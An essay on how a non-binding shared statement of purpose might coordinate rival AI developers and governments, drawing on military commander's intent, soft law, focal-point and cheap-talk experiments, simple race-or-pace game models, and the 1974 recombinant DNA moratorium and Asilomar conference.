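# Stating a common purpose for AI when no one commands the labs and states

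## What a statement of intent is, and what a commander adds to it

A commander's intent is a short statement of a military operation's purpose, its key tasks and the situation that should exist when it ends. Subordinates use it to decide what to do when their orders no longer fit events. The companies and governments that shape artificial intelligence (AI) also need a common purpose, because many separate actors make decisions about a technology that changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules for it. But nobody commands them, so any common purpose must come from texts they write or accept voluntarily, such as a summit declaration, a United Nations (UN) resolution or a public statement. A shared intent is a purpose that several independent actors use to guide their own decisions, though none can order the others. Whether it can work depends a good deal on how much of the success of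 a commander's intent comes from the statement and how much from the commander.

### Mission command and its Prussian origin

Intent is part of mission command, a practice in which a superior sets the aim and leaves the means to subordinates. The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the practice to Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. Prussian reformers realized that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did and needed authority to act on what they saw. The Germans called the resulting method *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics".

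The historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, dates the method later, to 1858, when Prussia's new regent issued an order against "premature intervention by superiors". He also describes a less smooth adoption. The army wrote the principle into its field manual in 1888, but officers were still arguing over it in the next century. Opponents feared that units acting on their own would fail to combine their mass and firepower. Independence was still the exception in 1944, when a German head of training put deviation from orders at 5 per cent and adherence at 95.

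### Purpose, key tasks and end state

Current American doctrine lets commanders choose their own format for the intent, but it names three parts the statement may include. The purpose explains how the operation serves the aims of the command above. Key tasks are what the force as a whole must do to succeed, such as holding a piece of ground, and the commander gives a reason for each so that subordinates can judge when a substitute would do. The end state describes the conditions the commander wants for friendly forces, the enemy, the terrain and civilians when the operation is over. The U.S. Army considers a statement longer than a brief paragraph probably too long, since soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Length varies more in practice. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision making, collected 97 intent statements that ranged from 21 to 484 words.

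When US troops landed on Utah Beach in Normandy on 6 June 1944, their plan failed but its purpose survived. Two of the guide boats had dropped out, the tidal current was strong and smoke hid the shore. The first troops came ashore about 2,000 yards south of their beaches, according to the US Army history *The Seaborne Assault*, and the assault sections could not carry out their specific missions in detail. On discovering the mistake, Brigadier General Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant division commander, said, "We'll start the war from right here," according to the US Army's *D-Day Historical Overview*. He went inland to find the causeways that led off the beach, came back, and coordinated an attack by two battalions on the defences in front of them. The troops then pushed on to their original objective.

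Luck helped, because the beach where the troops landed by mistake had fewer obstacles and weaker defences than the intended one. Rank also helped. Because a general was on the beach with them, the two battalion commanders did not have to work out separately what the landing was for and hope their answers agreed.

Without such a person, agreement is less reliable than the Utah story suggests. An experiment published in 2000 measured agreement in four active-duty US Army battalions. Each battalion commander wrote an order that included a statement of intent, and four company commanders planned from it. The investigator then gave every company commander two unexpected situations. In one, something blocked the company's mission, but the battalion's larger aim was still within reach. In the other, the company had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The company commanders' decisions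 matched what their superior wanted in 17 of 32 cases. After the investigator removed accidental matches and generous marking, the figure fell to 11, about a third. The officers who got it right referred back to the intent statement, while most of those who got it wrong did not. Sixteen company commanders are a small sample, but they served in the same army, had the same training and, within each battalion, reported to the same commander.

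### What the commander supplies, and what might replace it

The parties to a common purpose for AI have unequal power over one another. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States lead, with DeepSeek and Alibaba in China close behind. Their home governments can command them, at least in principle, through legislation, licences and export rules. Other states and blocs have more limited influence. The Netherlands is home to the maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan has the leading factories that use them, and the European Union can set terms for entry to a large market. The UN gives nearly every government a seat and a vote. Command therefore exists within countries, but not between them or between companies whose governments have chosen not to use it.

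A commander brings five things to the words of an intent:

- a single author
- a duty to obey
- a ruling when people dispute the meaning
- correction of those who stray
- resources

A commander gives a statement of intent a single author. Field Marshal William Slim, a British commander in the Second World War, recalled that the only part of an operation order he wrote himself was the paragraph stating his intention. The U.S. Army also expects commanders to prepare theirs personally. Readers can then interpret the paragraph by considering what one person meant. A summit text may have dozens of authors, each able to strike out a phrase, and the result can express no one's purpose in particular. The nearest substitute for a commander is a small drafting group, or a host government or respected individual who writes the text and asks others to accept or reject it as a whole.

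Labs and states have no close equivalent to military obedience. Law empowers a commander to enforce orders, which in American doctrine distinguishes military commanders from other leaders and managers. Subordinates also have a duty to act on their own initiative when orders stop making sense; they are "required, not just permitted" to do so. Labs and states have consent, plus whatever pressure comes from each one's expectations about the others. Their position is closer to that of a military coalition, where partners proceed by common agreement and governments attach "national caveats", limits on how others may use their troops. Coalitions do fight wars, so a common purpose might work without a duty to obey. But coalition partners are already on the same side, unlike American and Chinese developers. The strongest substitute for a duty to obey is domestic law, which lets a government impose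 a purpose it has accepted abroad on companies at home.

Armies rely heavily on conversation to settle disputed meaning. Commanders deliver their intent face to face when they can, so that subordinates can ask about unclear points at once. Letters can partly serve the same purpose. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and get as far into enemy country as he could. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. In a reply dated six days later, Sherman restated the aim in his own words, so Grant could check whether he had understood it. Developers and governments could do something similar fairly easily if each published what it takes a common text to require of it, and a secretariat or a panel of experts compared the answers. They would still lack a commander who can tell a signatory that its convenient reading is wrong.

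A loosely stated purpose does the most damage when someone needs correcting. American commanders remain responsible for what their subordinates do with delegated authority, and must check on them and redirect them. Stahel describes senior German officers who escaped that discipline in the Second World War. Some pursued operations of their own choosing and claimed to be following orders "to destroy the enemy", an aim broad enough to cover almost anything. A developer could likewise use "AI that benefits humanity" to justify either racing ahead or holding back. Auditors, regulators, journalists, investors and employees who speak out can all provide some correction. Other signatories can too, by dropping their own restraint, but punishing the offender that way also sets back the common purpose.

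Finally, a commander allocates resources, which the U.S. Army lists as information, forces, materiel and time. Without a commander, governments could fund safety research or lend testing staff and computing power, and labs could share what they learn about dangerous behaviour in their models. Time is harder to provide, because a company that slows down to make a system safer falls behind competitors that carry on, and only those competitors can offset the loss, by slowing down too.

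Armies also benefit from a shared background that no single commander provides. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, stress that initiative under mission command depends more on education and shared experience than on fixed procedures. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, go further and treat a common ethos, from squad leaders to senior officers, as a condition of mission command. AI researchers in rival companies read many of the same papers, and some have worked for more than one of those companies, so they share a technical vocabulary. They have much less of a common view about which risks are worth taking, and ministries in Washington and Beijing share even less.

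### The kinds of text, and soft law

These actors can issue five kinds of text, which differ in who speaks and in whether the speakers promise anything about their own conduct.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | UN member states, by vote or consensus | Recommends conduct, mainly to states |
| Summit declaration | Governments at a meeting, sometimes joined by companies | States common aims and may include promises by those who endorse it |
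| Leaders' call | One or more heads of government or other prominent figures | Asks others to act |
| Company commitment | One developer or several | Promises something about the developer's own conduct |
| Open letter | Anyone willing to sign, often researchers or employees | Asks developers or governments to act |

Written international commitments that are not legally binding are called soft law. Summit declarations are a standard example, and lawyers usually count General Assembly resolutions too. An open letter is not soft law, because its signers mostly ask something of other people.

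The Institut de Droit International (1987), a learned society of international lawyers, concluded that the UN Charter gives the General Assembly no power to enact rules that bind states in their relations with one another. The Assembly can make recommendations that help the law develop. The UN Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China each hold a veto there, so either can block a measure that would bind it.

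Governments often prefer soft law anyway. *The Choice of a Treaty*, an academic chapter on the UN's use of both forms, gives the main reasons: the process is simpler and faster than treaty-making, and it can include more participants. The last reason has some weight for AI, because companies can endorse a summit text but cannot become parties to an ordinary treaty between states. A resolution that only urges action can also gain authority later if governments keep citing it as a statement of what the law requires. The rules for such instruments are unfinished. In June 2026, Fife (2026), speaking for the drafting committee of the UN's International Law Commission, presented five draft conclusions on "non-legally binding international agreements", which the Commission had not yet adopted, even provisionally.

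*Soft Law*, an entry in the guide to humanitarian law by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, says that international organisations often reach agreement among states by using vague terms, and that this vagueness is often why no legal obligation results. It adds that precise recommendations can have an impact without being binding. If that is right, a drafter with no power to bind anyone should care more about a text's precision than its legal status.

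### Three tests of whether a text guides anyone

A statement of intent should let an actor infer what to do in a case its drafters did not foresee. The intent at Utah Beach did this, and the battalion experiment suggests a way to test for it, which is to invent a surprise and see whether the text settles anything about how to respond. Suppose a developer finds that its newest model can do most of the research needed to build the next one, a year before anyone expected it. The company can infer nothing in particular from "AI should be safe and beneficial." But "people must be able to check and stop any AI system that designs new AI systems" implies that the work must not move faster than people can review it, even if the drafters never imagined this model.

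A statement of intent should mean the same thing to rivals. Each can find a sentence clear and still read it differently, because each has a motive to choose the meaning that constrains the other side. Officers in the battalion experiment sometimes disagreed with their own superiors about terms in their shared doctrine, even though they had nothing to gain from it. Signatures are weak evidence of a shared reading, since vague wording makes a text easier to sign. A better test is to compare what the American and Chinese signatories each think the text forbids their own side and the other side from doing.

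One test of a statement of intent is whether anyone has made a sacrifice because of it, such as postponing a profitable release, letting inspectors in or giving up a line of research. The cause is hard to establish because companies delay products for many reasons and can cite a declaration to justify what they already planned to do. The case is stronger when an actor departs from an earlier plan and gives the text as its reason at the time, while similar actors that are not party to it carry on as before. Few real cases will offer all of that. A text only weeks old may also fail the test simply because no one has yet had occasion to make such a sacrifice.

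## How a text that binds no one can change what rivals do

A declaration with no penalties leaves labs and governments free to race, so it can change what they do only by changing what they expect each other to do. This can work because a company may be willing to slow down alongside its competitors but not alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each actor's best choice depends on what it expects the others to choose, and more than one outcome can be stable. If every company expects the rest to race, they all race, and none could do better by stopping alone. Restraint may be just as stable if every company expects the others to hold back.

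### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked people how they would meet someone in New York City if they had not agreed on a time or place and could not communicate. In the American Economic Association's retelling, they chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, the option people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Grand Central has no special merit as a meeting place, but Schelling had asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive there, so their shared background probably helped them settle on the same answer.

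Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ran a controlled version in 1994, and *Common salience* (Geurts, 2015) reports the results. They asked 88 people to name any flower, year, colour and positive number they liked. They asked 90 others the same questions, but told each to try to give the same answer as an unknown partner in the room.

| Question | Most common free answer | Most common answer when trying to match |
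|---|---|---|
| Flower | Rose, 35.2% | Rose, 66.7% |
| Year | 1971, 8.0% | 1990, 61.1% |
| Colour | Blue, 38.6% | Red, 58.9% |
| Number | 7, 11.4% | 1, 40.0% |

Only 6.8 per cent of the people who answered freely wrote 1990. Blue was the favourite colour, but red overtook it when people had to match each other's answers. So people who had to match looked for the answer a stranger would also look for, rather than just naming what they liked. A common purpose for AI could work the same way, and developers might settle on a limit that is nobody's favourite.

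In 1989 the philosopher Margaret Gilbert doubted that it is rational to choose an option just because it stands out. As Geurts sets out her argument, each player should choose the option only if the other will, so neither ever arrives at a reason to choose it. Geurts replies that real people reason less strictly than this and that it is sensible to allow for that in others. The experiments support Geurts on how people behave. But Gilbert is right that a focal point depends entirely on the belief that others will follow it, so one prominent company can do a declaration a lot of damage by openly doubting it.

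### Common knowledge

A focal point also has to be public enough that each side knows the other has seen it, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Suppose labs A and B would each slow down if the other did, and each tells a mediator so in private. The mediator then privately tells each lab that the other is willing. But A does not know whether B has been told, and if B has not, B may race as a precaution. Another private message could assure A that B has been told, but B would not know whether A received it. A joint announcement in front of both labs removes all these doubts at once.

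The announcement creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis first treated the idea fully in *Convention* (1969), where he used it to explain how people can keep to a practice such as driving on one side of the road without having agreed to it. Michael Chwe, a political scientist, applied it to ceremonies in *Rational Ritual* (2001). He argued that a coronation or a public oath matters because each person in the crowd can see the rest of the crowd watching. He found the same logic in television advertising. Companies selling products that are worth more when other people buy them too, such as a new kind of computer, paid more per viewer to appear on the most popular programmes, where viewers could assume that everyone else was watching.

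Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, summarises an experiment by Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer that isolates the effect. Players earned more if their group's median choice was high. The experimenters then changed the payoffs so that only a high median would give anyone a gain. Groups moved towards higher choices when this change was common knowledge, but the median stayed the same when players learned of it only privately.

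The best argument for the public ceremony of a summit is that it makes the signatures common knowledge. Ten private assurances may have less effect than one joint declaration, even if they contain the same words. But the publicity also makes it common knowledge when a leading developer doesn't sign.

### Law without sanctions

Richard McAdams, a law professor at the University of Chicago, used Schelling's idea to explain part of the power of law. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) looks at problems of coordination, while most scholars of compliance focus on problems of cooperation, where people gain by cheating and the law must threaten or persuade them. His example in the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* is a one-way street sign. A driver who sees it expects oncoming traffic to follow it, and so has a strong reason to follow it too,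 even if no police officer is near. McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, add that the effect needs neither penalties nor any belief that the law is legitimate. Drivers in a new society with no customs of the road would probably follow an announced rule because it let them predict what other drivers would do.

Coordinating traffic on a one-way street is easy because hardly anyone cares which direction the authorities pick. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, studied a harder case called hawk/dove, which resembles two drivers at a crossroads who each want to go first and who both do worst if neither gives way. A message that highlighted one of the two stable outcomes made that outcome more likely, even though the outcome favoured one player, and even when players could see that a random device had picked the message.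 A human speaker's message was significantly more effective than the device's only when the speaker had won the role on merit.

Gulati, a law professor who reviewed McAdams's book on the subject, pointed out that countries all over the world use much the same stop and yield signs, but the signs work far better in some places than in others. In his hometown in India, he wrote, most drivers did not seem to understand a stop sign. McAdams can answer that a sign works as a focal point only where drivers expect each other to heed it. That is a fair answer, but it means the sign's power depends largely on a history of people heeding signs. A new text about AI likewise depends on the record of earlier declarations, and readers who remember those as empty will expect little from it.

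### A worked example: pace or race

A small game shows how strong the expectations have to be. Two labs each choose either to race or to pace, which means going no faster than they can make their systems safe. Each cell lists how much each lab values the result overall, with Lab A's payoff first.

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| Lab A races | 8, 0 | 5, 5 |

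Both labs do best if both pace. But a lab that paces alone gets nothing, while a lab that races gets at least 5 whatever the other does. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pacing.

- Pacing gives A an expected 10*p*.
- Racing gives A an expected 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*), which is 5 + 3*p*.

Pacing is at least as good when 10*p* ≥ 5 + 3*p*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ 5/7. Lab A should pace only if it thinks B is at least 5/7 (about 71 per cent) likely to pace.

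Suppose A starts at 60 per cent confidence. Pacing is worth 6 and racing 6.8, so A races. If a joint declaration raises A's confidence to 80 per cent, pacing is worth 8 and racing 7.4, so A paces, although nobody has threatened or paid it. A declaration that raised A's confidence from 10 to 50 per cent would shift its beliefs twice as far, but A would still race. So a text can change what people believe without visibly changing what they do, and a later text may then change their conduct with a much smaller shift in belief.

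#### Five labs

Suppose there are five labs instead of two, and a single racer is enough to spoil the result for everyone who paces. Each lab now needs to believe, with a probability of at least 5/7, that all four of the others will pace. If it gives each rival the same independent probability *p* of pacing, then *p*⁴ must be at least 5/7, so *p* must be at least about 0.92. The 71 per cent that was enough for a single rival is no longer enough, because four rivals at 71 per cent each will all pace only about 26 per cent of the time. With ten labs, the required probability for each rival rises to about 0.96.

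Experiments suggest the same. Charness notes that in 1990 John Van Huyck and colleagues found that small fixed groups, but not large ones, reached the best outcome in a coordination game. People also do worse when they do not know how much restraint would avert a disaster.

The assumption that the labs decide independently is probably too pessimistic. Developers watch each other and read the same news, so if one paces, the others become more likely to. In the extreme case where the other four always act alike, a confidence of 5/7 in them as a group is enough again. A public text might be useful mainly because it can link several labs' decisions, even if it does little to make any one lab more trustworthy.

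#### When no statement can help

In the two-lab example, suppose a lab that races while its rival paces gets 12 instead of 8, perhaps because an unopposed lead is very valuable. Racing is then worth 12*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 7*p*. Its advantage over pacing is 5 − 3*p*, which is still 2 when the rival is certain to pace (*p* = 1). Racing therefore pays better whatever the rival does, and A would do better to race even if it fully believed its rival's promise to pace. Both labs end up with 5 when they could have had 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and no statement can solve it, however well worded.

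One way out is to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty that lowers a lone racer's payoff by more than 2. The other is to play more than once. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *d*, and each lab stops pacing for good once the other has raced. Racing then gains 2 now and loses 5 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*), so pacing is worthwhile when 5*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, that is, when *d* ≥ 2/7. A text becomes useful again under those conditions, because the labs need to agree on what counts as racing before they can respond to it. But they must also be able to detect racing, and the contest must not end after one round.

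### Aumann's objection

Even in the friendlier version, where a lone racer gets 8, promises have a problem that the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. A lab that has secretly decided to race gets 8 if its rival paces and 5 if its rival races. It therefore wants the rival to pace, and will promise to do the same if that helps. A lab that honestly intends to pace will make the same promise, so the promise doesn't show which kind of lab made it. Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending them doesn't change the payoffs and they bind no one.

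The objection depends on how much a lab gets by racing alone. If a lone racer got only 4, a lab that planned to race would want its rival to race too, because it would then get 5. It would have no reason to promise restraint, so rivals could take such a promise as good evidence that a lab meant to hold back.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but still suspected that talk would work. A lab that expects others to believe its promise to pace does best by keeping it, because if the others pace, it gets 10 for pacing and only 8 for racing. Whether the promise is honest therefore depends on whether the lab expects to be believed, which logic alone can't determine.

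Charness tested this with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students. They played ten rounds for money, with a new random partner each time. In each pair, one player could tick a written message saying which of two actions they intended to take. The payoffs followed Aumann's pattern. The cooperative action earned more on average only if the partner was likely enough to take it too. The minimum probability ranged from two-thirds to seven-eighths across versions, which includes the 5/7 threshold for the two labs above. Charness also ran sessions without messages, sessions in which the sender chose an action before writing the message, and a prisoner's dilemma.

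| Set-up | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promises kept | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | – | – | 16% |
| Message, then choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Choice, then message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message then choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

Cheap talk, meaning messages that bind no one, raised joint cooperation from 16 to 86 per cent in the kind of game where Aumann expected it to have no effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, where players earned more by breaking a promise, nine in ten senders broke theirs, and most of their partners had guessed they would. This rules out the simplest explanation for the increase, that people feel bound by whatever they have written.

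It made a large difference whether senders sent their message before or after they acted. When they had already acted, and receivers knew it, two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped cooperating almost entirely, and two were still mixed at the end. Under the most cautious statistical test, these sessions did not differ significantly from the ones without messages. AI developers order chips and build data centres years ahead, so a company that signs a declaration in the middle of a large expansion is much like a sender who has already acted. A declaration is more likely to work if it comes before the decisions it is about.

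A summit also differs from Charness's experiment because everyone promises at once. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton tested mutual promises in 1997, again with payoffs of Aumann's type. Charness reports that their players announced the cooperative action 81 per cent of the time but took it only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when nobody could send a message. When both players had promised, they kept their word only half the time. In a comparison game where a defector had no reason to mislead, they kept it 96 per cent of the time. These results partly support Aumann, because a motive to deceive does weaken mutual promises, but the promises still increase cooperation.

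Charness ran sessions with Clark's payoffs but one-way messages, and 84 per cent of pairs cooperated. The difference from Clark's result may come from Clark's two-way format, but it may also come from the change from computer messages to written ones, or from British students to Spanish ones. If the format is the reason, it could be better for one developer to commit first and the others to respond than for all of them to sign together, though one pair of experiments is weak evidence for redesigning a summit.

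### When rivals want different limits

This section has so far assumed that the labs agree about what pacing means. In practice, they may all prefer some limit to none but disagree about which one. The company with the most chips loses most from a cap on computing power, and the company whose AI systems are best at AI research loses most from a ban on using them for it.

Schelling thought the need to agree would override such differences. "Beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal," he wrote. In 2008 the economists Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich found that people were less willing to accept whatever signal was available than he had supposed. *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"* gives the instructions for a version in which players imagined being randomly matched with a University of Chicago student and had to choose between skyscrapers. A simpler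 version offered only the labels X and Y, and players earned money only if both picked the same one. X stood out a little because it comes before Y in the alphabet. The experimenters then changed the payoffs so that one player earned slightly more if both chose X, and the other earned slightly more if both chose Y.

van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, print those results beside their own repeat with 142 students in Germany. The percentages show how often two players would match.

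| Payoffs if both pick X | Payoffs if both pick Y | Matches, 2008 | Matches, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 64% | 93% |
| 5, 5.1 | 5.1, 5 | 38% | 49% |
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 46% | 49% |
| 5, 10 | 10, 5 | 47% | 50% |

In the 2008 experiment, a 2 per cent difference in payoffs was enough to wipe out the advantage of the focal point. Players matched less often than the half of the time they would have matched by tossing coins.

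The German players had to explain their choice in a message to a teammate, and these messages partly show how coordination fails. When payoffs were equal, over 95 per cent of the messages that showed any strategic thinking mentioned the label. In the unequal X and Y games about one in ten did, and most of the others started by assuming that people choose the option that pays them more. One player argued that "for 4ct one can also give in", expected the other side to reason the same way, and so chose the option with the higher payoff for their own side. If the other side reasons the same way, each expects the other to give in and they fail to coordinate.

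Larger stakes do not stop small differences in payoff from undermining coordination. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) gave 288 students in Norwich a single choice between A and B, with 50 pence, £5 or £15 at stake. When the payoffs were equal, the chance of a match was 75, 72 and 96 per cent respectively. When they were slightly unequal, it was 50 per cent at every stake. These stakes are far smaller than the fate of a company or a country, but the result is evidence against the idea that rivals will overlook small differences once enough depends on agreement.

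These players had only a faint hint, and no one had recommended X to them. A declaration is an explicit proposal, so it is more like the messages in McAdams and Nadler's hawk/dove game, which did influence people with opposed interests. Together, the experiments suggest that an obvious option is a poor substitute for an explicit proposal when interests diverge. They also suggest that drafters should look for limits that burden the main rivals about equally, since even a small visible advantage for one side distracts everyone.

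### Which game is the AI race?

People who think that statements are useless usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. On this view, the first developer of a sufficiently powerful system gains a permanent advantage over its rivals, and a rival that slows down makes it easier for others to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a contest, in which teams can cut back on safety to finish sooner. In the model, the danger can increase with more teams, more enmity between them and, less obviously, more knowledge of one another's capabilities. Openness therefore doesn't always help, though telling rivals what a lab intends to do is different from telling them how close behind they are.

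The case for a coordination game starts with the harm that a racer does to itself. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that the usual arms-race picture may be wrong, because a lab that wins by building something it cannot control gains nothing. In the numbers above, if the lone racer's prize is 12 when all goes well, and *c* is the probability of a disaster that leaves everyone with 0, then racing against a pacer is worth 12(1 − *c*). This is less than 10 when *c* exceeds one-sixth. A lab that puts the risk at 10 per cent values the lone race at 10.8 and should always race, while one that puts it at 30 per cent values it at 8.4 and should pace if it is at least about 76 per cent sure that its rival will pace.

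So two companies with the same technology and ambitions can face different payoffs purely because they disagree about the danger. If the more worried company thinks its rival puts the danger at 10 per cent, it should expect the rival to race, so it should race too. Unlike a promise to slow down, a statement about how dangerous AI is can therefore change the payoffs as the less worried company sees them, if it persuades that company. If it does so in public, the other company also learns that racing has become less appealing to both.

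A third possibility is hawk/dove. Suppose that a lone racer still gets 12 but that a race between two labs is so reckless that each can expect −5. Each lab would then race if its rival paced, and pace if its rival raced. If a text asked everyone to pace, each lab would have reason to race instead. In the stable outcomes, one leads and the other follows. Both would rather lead, and it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing agreeing to follow. Talk of building an unbeatable national lead makes most sense in this game, since a rival that is convinced it will meet a racer should give way, but if both countries race, each can expect −5.

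The repeated game gives some reason for hope, because developers release one model after another and have many chances to respond to each other. That reason disappears if a single step could settle the contest. The most likely such step is AI systems doing the research for their own successors, since a lead of a few months might then grow too fast for anyone to respond. The closer developers think they are to that point, the more the current round looks like the last one, and the less the threat of future retaliation deters them.

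The payoffs in an AI race depend heavily on what a text asks for. A developer that ignores a call to stop all training may gain years on rivals that obey. One that ignores a call to keep readable logs of what its AI agents do gains a little speed at most. The payoff in the lone racer's cell could easily be 12 for the larger request and 8 for the smaller one, even among the same companies in the same month. Those who draft a common purpose cannot choose how much the companies trust each other, but they have some influence over the payoffs through what they request. The most sensible starting point is probably the largest request that a developer would want to honour if it were sure that everyone else would.

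These questions help to identify the game in a particular case:

- If a lab were certain that every rival would pace, would it pace too? If it would still race, a statement needs a penalty, a reward or a credible future response behind it.
- How many rivals could spoil the result by racing alone, and how sure can each lab be of every one of them?
- Would a lab that secretly planned to race still want the others to pace? If so, its promise is weak evidence, and its spending and hiring are better evidence.
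- Has it already made the investments that decide its speed?
- Does the proposed limit cost the main rivals about the same, and do they think it does?
- How dangerous does each lab believe the race to be, and what does it think its rivals believe?
- Could the others detect a breach in time to respond, and would there still be anything left to compete for when they did?

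## What earlier non-binding declarations changed

Governments, armies and rival scientists have to keep a promise for years, much longer than the few hours students spend playing for small sums in an experiment. Four non-binding texts are old enough to judge over years: a 1974 call by biologists to suspend some experiments, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an American-Soviet sentence about nuclear war from 1985, and an American-Chinese pledge on commercial hacking from 2015. Behaviour changed after each of them, but in every case something else was happening that could also explain the change.

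### The biologists' pause of 1974

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. They usually copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some of them worried that a laboratory strain might carry a dangerous gene into the population. In a letter published in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other American scientists asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signers also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research,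 to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

They had no authority over anyone. But several of them had invented the techniques, and they were giving up experiments of their own.

#### Who complied

Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists observed the moratorium universally, though both had helped organise the response to the hazard. Cook-Deegan wrote more cautiously in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, that there are no known violations. Nobody inspected laboratories during those months, so a breach could have gone unnoticed.

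The behaviour of individuals is better evidence. A month after the letter appeared, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum about it. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Curtiss pledged to stop experiments of the first type that he already had under way. Peterson (2010) reports in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that a supplier of the enzymes that cut DNA enclosed a printed notice with one shipment, saying it had sold them on the understanding that the buyer would not use them for the listed experiments. Peterson also shows that some of the restraint was less voluntary than it looked. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the Medical Research Council in effect banned every experiment on the list.

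Some European scientists took the letter badly. *Nature* dropped a word when it printed the text, and the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson read the printed version as a ban on work he had been doing for years. Others suspected a trick. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a Zürich biologist who recalled a colleague complaining that the Americans were creating a "closed shop", in which they could explore their first results while everyone else held off. The suspicion had some basis. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) notes that Stanford filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, which the letter did not rule out. A leader who proposes a pause should expect rivals to ask what it will be doing in the meantime.

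#### Asilomar and the NIH's money

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 150 participants, most of them molecular biologists, and 16 journalists. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the moratorium to end and objected to the strict categories that one of the working groups had proposed. On the last morning, the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Four or five then raised their hands against the statement as a whole, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had also signed the letter. The statement called for stricter laboratory precautions for kinds of experiments estimated to be more dangerous, and it advised against a few experiments altogether for the time being.

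Within about a day, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH had no such rules to enforce during the first seven months, so its funding can explain the original pause only to the extent that scientists expected them. They may well have expected them, since the letter had asked for such rules.

After February 1975, NIH funding explains much more of the compliance. The NIH had no legal power to regulate research, and its authority covered only its own staff, grant holders and contractors. But it paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Private companies were not covered, and Yi records that critics raised this at an NIH hearing on the draft guidelines.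 Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say that companies complied voluntarily. But companies that hoped to sell a drug also had a strong commercial reason to comply. Peterson describes how the US health secretary told the Food and Drug Administration to announce that it would approve recombinant DNA products only if their makers had followed the guidelines.

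The Asilomar statement also gave outsiders a standard for judging the NIH itself. In mid-1975 the committee drafted permanent guidelines that many biologists thought weaker than what the conference had agreed on. Berg objected, 48 biologists at a workshop signed a joint protest, and newspapers covered the dispute. The committee tightened the draft that December, and the NIH issued the guidelines in mid-1976.

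#### What the breaches cost

Cook-Deegan counts two known violations of the guidelines. Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat genes for insulin and growth hormone with a carrier that the NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Axel Ullrich, who cloned the insulin gene, apparently misunderstood the difference between approval and certification at first. He knew by 4 February that the carrier lacked certification, but he destroyed the bacteria only on 19 March, after his laboratory chief had talked to the NIH's deputy director. A reporter at *Science* made the episode public in September. Yi takes it as a sign that the rules did little to control a commercial race. Cook-Deegan is more forgiving, because the breach began by accident and the carrier turned out to be safer than the alternatives. Both can be right,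 since the rules made a leading laboratory destroy a prize result and redo the work, but only after several weeks, and the laboratory kept quiet about the breach.

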